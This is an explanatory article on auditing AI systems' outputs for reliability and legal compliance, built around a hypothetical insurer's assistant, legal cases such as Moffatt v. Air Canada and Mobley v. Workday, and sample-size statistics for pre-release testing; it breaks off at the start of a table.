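# Auditing AI outputs for reliability and legal compliance

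## What is an audit of an AI system's outputs?

An audit of an AI system's outputs is a documented check of what the system produces, such as answers, scores or decisions, against a criterion fixed in advance, by someone who can report failure. Companies use these systems to answer customers, sort job applications and price insurance, and the systems make mistakes that no employee wrote or approved. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* cites in its notes a March 2024 report by the news site The Markup that New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. Asking the chatbot a few hundred ordinary business questions and comparing its replies with the city's rules would probably have revealed the problem before the press reported it. Companies are increasingly expected to check outputs this way before and after release, as well as to pay for harm that occurs.

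### The system and the companies behind it

Suppose an insurer's website has an assistant that gives 200,000 answers a month about coverage and claims. A customer asks it about a burst pipe. The reply comes from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, but the model on its own contains nothing about this insurer's policies. A software company has added written instructions, a search tool that fetches passages from policy booklets and claim records, a filter that blocks some replies, and the chat window. The AI system is the model together with all these additions. A wrong answer can start in any of these parts. For example, a good model will give a wrong reply if the search tool supplies last year's booklet.

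The definitions in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, cover several kinds of output, including predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. For the insurer, an estimate of repair costs is a prediction, the reply about the burst pipe is content, and advice to a claims handler to refuse a claim is a recommendation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. So the insurer could turn the advice into a decision by having software apply it without the claims handler, even if the model's output stayed the same.

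The software company is the assistant's developer, and the insurer is its deployer, the company that uses it with customers. EU law calls the developer the provider. It also applies that term to a company that has a system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name, so an insurer that commissioned an assistant and launched it under its own brand could hold both roles. In the example, the roles are separate because the software company sells the assistant to several insurers under its own name.

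### Criterion, evidence, judgement, report

A 2015 quality management standard from ISO, the international standards body, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. The EU's railway agency (ERA) reprints this definition in *Audit*. The definition applies to AI with little change.

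Before an audit begins, the auditor needs a criterion, which is the standard that an output must meet. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sets out that this criterion can be technical, legal or ethical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, applies a similar test to legislation by excluding from its count any requirement for periodic audits that doesn't specify what the audits examine.

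The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how much an audit's result can depend on the criterion chosen. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the dispute in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in false positives (people rated likely to reoffend who did not) that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data and each was right by its own criterion, so an auditor who chose the criterion after seeing the numbers could have reported either result.

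The auditor next needs evidence, which for an audit of outputs means the outputs themselves, each with the question that prompted it, the date, the system version and the passages that the search tool fetched. Reading 200,000 answers a month is impractical, so the auditor usually draws a sample from a defined population, such as every answer given in October. The auditor uses the sample to estimate the error rate, which is the share of that population that fails the criterion.

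A grader, such as a claims handler, a lawyer or another AI model, then has to judge each output. The auditor has to decide beforehand how to count answers that are hard to judge, such as one that is accurate but omits an exclusion.

The last part of an audit is the report, and the auditor must be free to write in it that the system failed. The report also needs a date and a version number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies change the model or the software around it and users change their habits. It proposes that each finding state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

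Several other activities look like audits and often supply evidence for them.

- **Benchmarks** are shared sets of test questions for comparing models. The insurer's customers do not ask benchmark questions, and a score has no pass mark until someone sets one. Companies can also tune a product to a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's "dieselgate" scandal over rigged emissions tests.
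- **Red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A red team can prove that a failure is possible. Because its members went looking for it, their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will meet it.
- **Monitoring** is repeated or continuous measurement after release, which the US standards institute NIST divides into six categories. Its main purpose is to catch drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system or its surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable.
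- **Certification** is a formal statement by an outside body that a company or product meets a set of requirements, normally after an audit. The EU's conformity assessment is a related procedure, by which a product is shown to meet legal requirements before sale.

Writers disagree about what counts as an audit. The survey of national rules classes red-teaming and capability tests as evaluation, which measures what a model does, and audits and certification as verification, which checks whether claims hold. Brundage and colleagues include both activities in an audit. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, go further and include "risk audits", open-ended inquiries into how a system works and what could go wrong. Such inquiries are useful and may find errors that nobody had thought to write a criterion for, but without a criterion, it is hard to see how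 a company could fail one.

### What the auditor examines

In an audit of outputs, an auditor of the insurer's assistant could compare 1,000 of its answers from October with the policy booklets. An audit of the model would cover only the language model, including, for example, its training data or how faithfully it summarises a passage it is given. An audit of the whole system would also cover the search tool, the filter and the handover to human staff. An audit of company procedures would cover who tests and approves new versions and what happens to complaints. Mökander and colleagues recommend combining audits of the developer's governance, of the model before release and of each application built on it, using the results of each audit in the next.

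The difference matters most when a company passes an audit of its procedures but its AI system still gives wrong answers. Suppose the insurer's rules require a test of 500 questions before each new version goes live, a manager's signature on the results and a log of complaints. The auditor finds all the required records in place and passes the company. But in March the insurer stopped covering flood damage to basements, and nobody updated the booklet that the search tool fetches or the answer key for the 500 questions. The assistant still tells customers that the policy covers this damage, and the test counts that reply as correct.

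Standards bodies acknowledge this limit. ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, applies to a company's management system, not its products. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* cautions that certification does not necessarily mean every product will conform. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, also covers management systems, and ISO/IEC (2025) describe certification under it as an outside assessment of the company's management system. A customer who sees the certificate learns something about how the insurer runs its AI but very little about whether the answer on burst pipes is right.

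Checking only outputs also has a weakness. October's sample may be clean because nothing changed that month, and it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a stale booklet in November. Testing a single component can mislead in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one part examined in isolation. For example, testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem with the basement answers.

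### Who carries it out

ISO calls an internal audit a first-party audit. The organisation checks itself, or hires someone to do it, for its own purposes. The auditors must not be responsible for the activity they check, so the insurer's audit department qualifies but the team that runs the assistant does not. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party does the checking. The insurer conducts one if it examines the software company's testing before renewing the contract, even if it pays a consultancy to do the work. A third-party auditor is independent of both developer and deployer. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classify certification audits and audits required by law as third-party audits.

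Internal auditors can see the most and can act before release, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to regard their audits as credible and that companies rarely publish the results. Third-party auditors are more credible but often have less access. They may also depend on fees from the company they are auditing, so Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties and for other ways of paying auditors. A checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), includes rules that address part of this problem for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may not sell its client advice on AI management or carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections".

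Outsiders were the first to audit AI systems. Mökander and colleagues date the research field to 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*, on how researchers could detect discrimination by online platforms without the platforms' help. ProPublica's work on COMPAS followed in 2016. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-analysis software and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. These auditors examined products already in use, mostly by studying their inputs and outputs.

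In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a five-stage audit for employees to carry out before a product's launch. In scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm. In mapping, they identify the people involved and begin a list of possible failures, a technique borrowed from aerospace and medical devices. They then collect the documents on the data and the model, and test the system against the listed risks. In the final stage, reflection, they weigh the results against the company's declared principles. The audit can lead the company to abandon the product.

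The paper applies this procedure to two hypothetical clients. One wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death. The other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors find that even this seemingly harmless product would exclude customers who smile differently, including some autistic people. Because both clients are invented, the paper has no data on how many errors the procedure catches. It also predates ChatGPT by nearly three years, and each of its example systems does one narrow task. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, although the idea of an internal audit before launch has lasted.

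### Reliable answers and lawful answers

Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable outputs under the conditions in which people use it. Legal compliance is separate from reliability. Raji and colleagues borrow the example of a power plant from environmental research. The plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting the river.

Suppose local law gives the insurer's customers 60 days to contest a refused claim, but the insurer's booklet mistakenly says 30. If the assistant answers 30 days every time, however the question is phrased, it is perfectly reliable when measured against the booklet, but every answer misstates the customer's legal rights. Conversely, a tool that sorts incoming photographs into "car" and "house" and gets one in five wrong is unreliable. If clerks re-sort the photographs before anyone acts on them, the errors waste time but probably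 break no law. An auditor can check against both company policy and statute in the same audit, and ISO expressly allows combined criteria, but the two checks need separate results.

The insurer's assistant makes an error if its answer contradicts the policy wording, the claim record or the insurer's published service information as they stood on the day the customer asked. It also makes an error if it omits an exclusion or deadline that would change what the customer ought to do, or fails to answer a question that those documents settle. Clumsy or long-winded answers do not count as errors. Suppose also that the law forbids insurers to misstate what a policy covers, to disclose one customer's data to another, and to discriminate unfairly, as Colorado's insurance law does. These legal violations overlap only partly with the errors above.

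| What the assistant does | Error against the insurer's documents? | Unlawful in the example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denies that the policy covers hail damage, when it does | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the wrong closing time for the claims phone line | Yes | No, unless the customer misses a legal deadline as a result |
| Finds no answer to a question that the booklet settles | Yes | Usually not |
| Gives 30 days to contest a refusal, as the booklet does | No | Yes |
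| Correctly reports the state of another customer's claim | No | Yes |
| Answers accurately, but sends customers from one ethnic group to the phone line twice as often | No, if each referral is correct by itself | Possibly |

An error rate of 1 percent would mean 2,000 wrong answers a month, and that figure would not include anything in the last three rows. The problem in the final row is the hardest to find because no single conversation contains it. A grader who read transcripts one at a time could pass them all. The auditor has to compare groups of customers, which requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group.

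## When is a company responsible for its AI's errors?

A company is usually responsible for what its AI system tells customers or decides about them, much as it is for its brochures and its staff's decisions. In the best-known cases since 2024, courts and regulators have mostly rejected attempts to blame the software or the person who trusted it. But the kind of law determines what the injured person or the regulator must prove, and how much it helps the company to have checked the AI's outputs.

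| Legal route | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Does it help to have checked the outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed the person a duty of care and carelessly gave false or misleading information. The person reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Yes, as evidence of care |
| Deceptive claim (US) | The company made a claim about its product that was false, misleading or unsupported | Yes, if the results support the claim as worded |
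| Discrimination by effect (US) | A selection practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. The employer may answer that the job requires it | Only indirectly, if the company finds the disparity in time to remove it |
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement about the claimant reached other people. US law also requires fault | In the US, on the question of fault. Against a German injunction, no |
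| Sector rules | The company did not do what the rule requires | Yes, where the rule requires the check |
| Contract | The work fell short of what the company promised | Not if the work still falls short |

Product liability and the personal liability of directors have tests of their own.

### A wrong answer to a customer

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no such claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim. In February 2023 an employee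 conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Most elements of negligent misstatement were easy to establish. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the answer was wrong, and Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Relying on the chatbot was reasonable because a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

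Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the text. That defence failed for lack of proof, so the decision does not settle whether a contract term could have protected the airline.

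The tribunal found, on very little evidence, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The airline had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, the decision mentions no test records, and the tribunal inferred carelessness almost directly from the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage. A higher court might want more evidence of carelessness, since a careful company can still make a mistake. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, and the law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in a message headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". The case does not show whether an audit would have protected Air Canada legally, because the airline offered none. In practice, comparing the chatbot's answers about refunds with the airline's own policy pages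 would probably have exposed the error.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages appear to be C$20 too low. The fares and taxes itemised in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, but the tribunal made two C$10 errors when adding them up.

### Accuracy claims without evidence

A company that advertises an accuracy figure in the US needs evidence for it when it makes the claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3 percent accurate. According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, filed by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), students in Norway had built the tool's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing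 copy and other everyday prose.

| Workado's detector | Percent |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy that Workado advertised, for text of any kind | 98.3 |
| Students' best accuracy result on non-academic text | 74.5 |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2 |

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the product's accuracy as 53 percent and compared it to a coin toss. That figure covers only AI-written text. The 74.5 percent figure also includes the model's accuracy on human writing, so it is the fairer comparison with Workado's claim, but it is still far too low to support that claim.

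Workado ran no tests on the kinds of text its customers submitted. It relied on the students' results for academic writing, although the students had also published worse results for other text. The FTC did not have to show that any particular customer had lost money. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) explains that, under the settlement, the company may make claims about its detectors only with evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making the claim. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

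Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised error rates of under 0.001 percent for "critical" hallucinations, meaning invented content, and the equivalent, under 1 per 100,000, for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. The company paid nothing in the settlement but accepted stricter requirements for its marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

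The parties settled, so no court established the true rate. The claim would in any case be very hard to support. A company would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

### When the rule or the contract requires the check

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small drug manufacturer in Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. US manufacturing rules make a company's quality unit responsible for approving such documents. In a warning letter of 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration told the owner that failing to review the AI's documents for accuracy and compliance was itself a violation. The agency did not need to show that a wrong specification had harmed a patient.

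Inspectors had also found that Purolea sold drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to the agency, the owner replied that the AI agent had never said validation was required. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for these tasks.

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter to Purolea as the first time the agency cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI. Inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so the agency would probably have sent a warning letter even without the AI violation. Such a letter states the agency's position without a court having ruled on it.

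Deloitte Australia reviewed its AI's output but missed errors. Australia's employment department had hired the firm, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to examine the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The final report of July 2025 cited books and articles that do not exist. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. The staff had been trained to check outputs against source materials, and their review "corrected some errors", but not all. An academic noticed the false references, and a journalist asked about them. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have caught the invented books before publication.

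The department demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In letters released under the heading *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025), its deputy secretary argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte said it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department disputed this because nobody there had heard that AI was the cause. CFO Dive confirmed the refund. No court ruled on the matter, and Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

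Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a second, "comprehensive" review, and the firm supplied a corrected report in September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version with a further corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### False statements about other people

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false statements about a publishing house in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview linked the publisher to subscription traps and dubious business practices, apparently by mixing in information about other companies. The publisher complained on 2 February and later told the court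 that a search on 10 February had produced a similar text.

Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and was therefore liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. This is the usual European rule for search engines and websites that host other people's content, but the court refused to apply it. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an analysis by the law firm SKW Schwarz, gives the court's reasons. The overview was a continuous text in the system's own words, made connections that appeared in none of the sources, and gave advice, such as not to pay unjustified demands. An average user would take it as Google's answer. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the court also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

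The overview had changed by the time of the hearing, but the court held that similar statements could return because nobody can fully predict what the system will write. German law allows such an injunction without proof of carelessness, so an excellent testing record would not have been a defence. Comparing each sentence of the overview with its cited source might still have caught the false statements.

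Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a dispute over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the Berlin case was a trademark case with a different legal test. But the Berlin judges gave weight to the text staying close to the search results and linking every statement to one. SKW Schwarz concludes that the further an answer moves from its sources, the more likely the provider is to be treated as its author. Auditing whether answers are faithful to their sources could therefore reduce both the number of false statements and the chance that a court attributes them to the company.

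Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that in the US, a claimant must also prove fault, and the law presumes an identifiable human speaker. Often nobody at the company has seen a chatbot's statement before the user does. Fault then has to lie in how the company built, tested or corrected the system, so its test records and its response to complaints are important evidence.

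### Developer or deployer?

In the cases above, the company that dealt with the public was the obvious one to hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a system and another uses it to make decisions, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells hiring software that scores and sorts applications. Derek Mobley and other rejected applicants allege that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, only that the tools have an unjustified, disproportionate effect.

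The court accepted that Workday, though not these applicants' employer, could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 the judge went further under California law, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability as an agent must depend on its customers' liability. A developer in this position is directly liable for its own part in the screening, though the employers may still be liable for theirs.

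These rulings decide only that the claims may proceed. In July 2026, the judge refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. At that point, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory of discrimination by effect, but private claimants can still rely on it.

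Contracts between developer and deployer can move the cost of an error but usually cannot remove the injured person's claim. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly denies hail cover to hundreds of customers, and putting this right costs $400,000. If the insurer's contract caps the software company's liability at one year's fees, or $50,000, the insurer bears at least $350,000 even if the software company was entirely at fault. It still has to pay its customers, who never agreed to the cap. The FDA took a similar position towards Purolea, telling the owner that a drug manufacturer is responsible for quality "regardless of agreements in place with a contract facility".

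Contract terms can also determine who holds the evidence. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data because Workday's standard agreement gives its customers ownership of that data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some employers had told the claimants to ask Workday. A deployer that wants to audit a hiring tool should settle in the contract who keeps the scores and decisions and who may examine them.

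### Is there a duty to prevent errors?

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcome the Munich ruling as the accountability "we need". The applicable law determines whether such accountability includes a duty to prevent errors as well as to pay for them.

The drug rules come closest to requiring companies to review AI output, since Purolea broke them by failing to review documents, regardless of what the documents contained. An injunction like the one against Google also covers future output, because the company must prevent the same statements from reappearing or risk a penalty of up to €250,000 each time. The FTC's order requires Workado to have test results only if it advertises its detector's accuracy, and does not require the detector to be accurate.

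Negligence law requires only reasonable care, so the insurer would not be negligent merely because 1 percent of its assistant's answers were wrong. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against the cost of preventing it. A wrong closing time for the phone line does little damage, but a wrong deadline for contesting a refusal can make a family lose its claim. Testing every answer about deadlines is cheap, so an insurer that didn't do it would struggle to defend its conduct.

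Accountability does not always include a legal duty to prevent errors. Outside sector rules, companies mostly have a reason to check AI outputs rather than an obligation. That reason can be weak when losses are small and scattered. Air Canada's C$812.02 liability was less than most auditors charge for a day, and few customers would pursue a claim for 15 months over such a sum.

### When an audit helps and when it hurts

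Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 answers before launch and finds 40 errors, 25 of them about water damage. It replaces an outdated booklet, tests that topic again and finds one error in 300 answers. It then launches with a warning to confirm large claims by phone. If a customer later sues over a wrong answer, these records are good evidence of reasonable care, even though the system still makes mistakes. They would be much weaker evidence if the test had contained no questions about water damage, or if the insurer had changed the model since.

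If the insurer instead launches without replacing the booklet, the same report proves that it released the system knowing about the fault and which customers would be affected. This would give a claimant very strong evidence of carelessness, and in some countries a court could add punitive damages. A complaint can also show that a company knew about an error. After the employee's email of February 2023, Air Canada could no longer have claimed to be unaware of the chatbot's error if another passenger was misled.

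Companies therefore have a reason to keep test results confidential. Attorney–client privilege allows them to withhold confidential communications with their lawyers made to get legal advice. The applicants suing Workday asked for its bias-testing data, and on 29 May 2026 the court held that privilege covered it. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had published an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

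A company can thus advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people who say the product harmed them. But if it wants to use the results in court as proof of care, it generally has to disclose them. It also risks losing the privilege if engineers use privileged tests in their everyday work, because the court relied on the tests' legal purpose. Maatman and colleagues advise employers to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. That makes sense for defending a lawsuit, but it could keep results from the staff best placed to fix the product.

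A company can also avoid damaging test results by not testing. In an earlier dispute in the case, the applicants asked for the group-membership data behind any bias evaluation of the models in question. The Northern District of California denied the request in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) because Workday represented that "no such data exists". The denial shows that a claimant cannot obtain results that a company never produced. It is not evidence that Workday avoided collecting the data, and the company evidently did other testing.

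Companies have only a weak incentive to avoid testing where the law treats missing evidence as a violation, as it did for Purolea and Workado. Avoiding tests is also risky in a negligence case, because the company will have little evidence that it took care. The incentive is strongest in discrimination cases, where testing is often voluntary, good intentions are no defence to a claim based on effects, and claimants may be unable to show a disparity without data that only the companies hold. Even then, a company that runs no tests may not be able to claim ignorance. The court ordered Workday to hand over its reports to the government on the make-up of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could help to show what it knew about possible disparities.

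## How is reliability tested before release?

Before release, an auditor runs the AI system on a sample of cases, counts the errors and compares the estimated error rate with a limit the company set beforehand. The company then releases the system, restricts it or withholds it. The test result means little unless the cases resemble those the system will face in use, the test covers the whole system and the grader can recognise a wrong answer.

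Guidance on these tests is recent and voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests of models, so the auditor of a complete application has to adapt it. Singapore's IMDA provides guidelines for testing applications in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

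### Use, failures and limits

The insurer first writes down what its assistant is for. The assistant will answer home-insurance customers' questions about cover, claims and deadlines from the current policy booklets and claim records, but it will not approve or refuse claims. The audit result applies only to this use, so the insurer needs new test cases if it later adds car insurance.

The insurer then lists the ways the assistant could fail and ranks them by how much harm each would do. Wrong deadlines need a stricter limit than wrong closing times, so it allows errors in fewer than 1 percent of all answers and fewer than 0.1 percent of answers about deadlines.

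The insurer has to set these limits, like any audit criterion, before it sees the results. Statistics cannot determine them, because they depend on how serious a mistake would be and on how well the alternative performs, such as how often the insurer's phone staff get the same questions wrong.

### Building the test set

The best source of test questions is what customers have already asked in phone calls, emails and website searches. Real questions contain spelling mistakes, omissions and false assumptions that employees rarely think to include when they write test questions. But people may ask a chatbot different things than they ask on the phone. The insurer can find out with a small pilot in which staff check every answer before it goes to the customer.

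A random sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. If 2 percent of questions concern deadlines, 2,000 randomly chosen questions include only about 40 on deadlines. The auditor therefore adds, say, 300 more deadline questions and reports their results separately, because mixing them into the main sample would overstate the overall error rate. If the assistant gets 12 of the 300 wrong, its error rate on deadlines is 4 percent. Because deadline questions are rare, these errors amount to 0.08 percent of all answers, or 160 a month. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would probably miss the problem.

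The developer must not use the final test questions to improve the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a handful of questions for first experiments, a separate set for adjusting instructions and settings, and a final set that nobody looks at until the adjustments are finished. It calls failing to keep these sets separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in trying to get a model's best performance in a test.

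A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that companies used to compare models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a SWE-bench Verified score alone no longer shows how capable a model is.

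Faulty questions are common even in carefully written benchmarks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 251 groups of easy questions and discarded 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. The insurer should have a claims lawyer check its answer key against both the policy and the law. Otherwise the key could contain the booklet's mistaken 30-day deadline.

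### Testing the whole system

A system can be unreliable even if its model is very accurate. Suppose the search tool fetches the right passage for 97 percent of questions, the model answers correctly from the right passage 99 percent of the time, and the filter lets 99 percent of correct answers through. If these failures are independent and the model cannot answer without the right passage, customers get a correct answer about 95 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99). A test of the model alone would show a 1 percent error rate, but customers would fail to get a correct answer about 5 percent of the time.

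Most tests still focus on models. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3 percent target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that consider how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. There are some practical examples, such as Resaro's outside test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which the firm describes in *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*.

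Reliability also depends on a model's settings. With many models, companies can choose how much computation to use for reasoning before each answer. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2 percent of tries at a very high setting and 5.1 percent at a low one. A company that tested the model at the very high setting but released it at the low one could therefore more than double its error rate. The hosting company can matter too, because hosts may run the same model with materially different capabilities.

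The auditor should send the test questions through the interface that customers will use, with the same instructions, search tool, filter and settings, and record the version of each. The test should also include the handover to human staff, because a correct referral doesn't help a customer if the phone line has closed.

### How many cases?

An assistant that correctly answers all n questions an auditor draws at random may still have an error rate above zero. If the rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 correct answers, for example, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

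| Error rate that the auditor wants to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Wrong answers a month at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 299 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 200 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 20 |

Even an error rate of 0.5 percent means 1,000 wrong answers a month for this insurer. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many test cases. Errors in the sample also raise the number needed. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor needs 473 cases if one fails and 628 if two do.

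A small test will also fail many good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent is well within the insurer's limit of 1 percent but has only a 22 percent chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. With 2,000 questions, the auditor can allow up to 12 errors and still conclude that the rate is below 1 percent. The same assistant would pass this larger test about 79 percent of the time.

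The insurer should also decide in advance what happens after a failed test. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-case test. If the insurer retests the same assistant on a new sample after each failure, the chance that it passes within three attempts is 14 percent. The report should therefore list every attempt.

All these figures depend on the cases being independent. If the assistant answers fifty questions from the same outdated booklet, all fifty answers can be wrong for the same reason. The auditor learns much less from them than from fifty questions about different documents.

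### Right once or right every time

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor asks each question several times. The auditor can then measure both the share of all tries that succeed and the share of questions that the system gets right every time. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. For example, a system with a 98 percent chance of success on each try has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding on four tries in a row.

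The formula is wrong when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the assistant always gets the same 98 of 100 questions right and always gets the other two wrong. It succeeds on 98 percent of single tries, and it still gets 98 percent of the questions right every time, however often the auditor repeats them. Failures are not independent here, because if the assistant fails a question once, it will fail it again.

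Kelly and colleagues, all at Google, measured both kinds of success. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and calculated how often each would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row.

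| Success rate | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average of the top five models |
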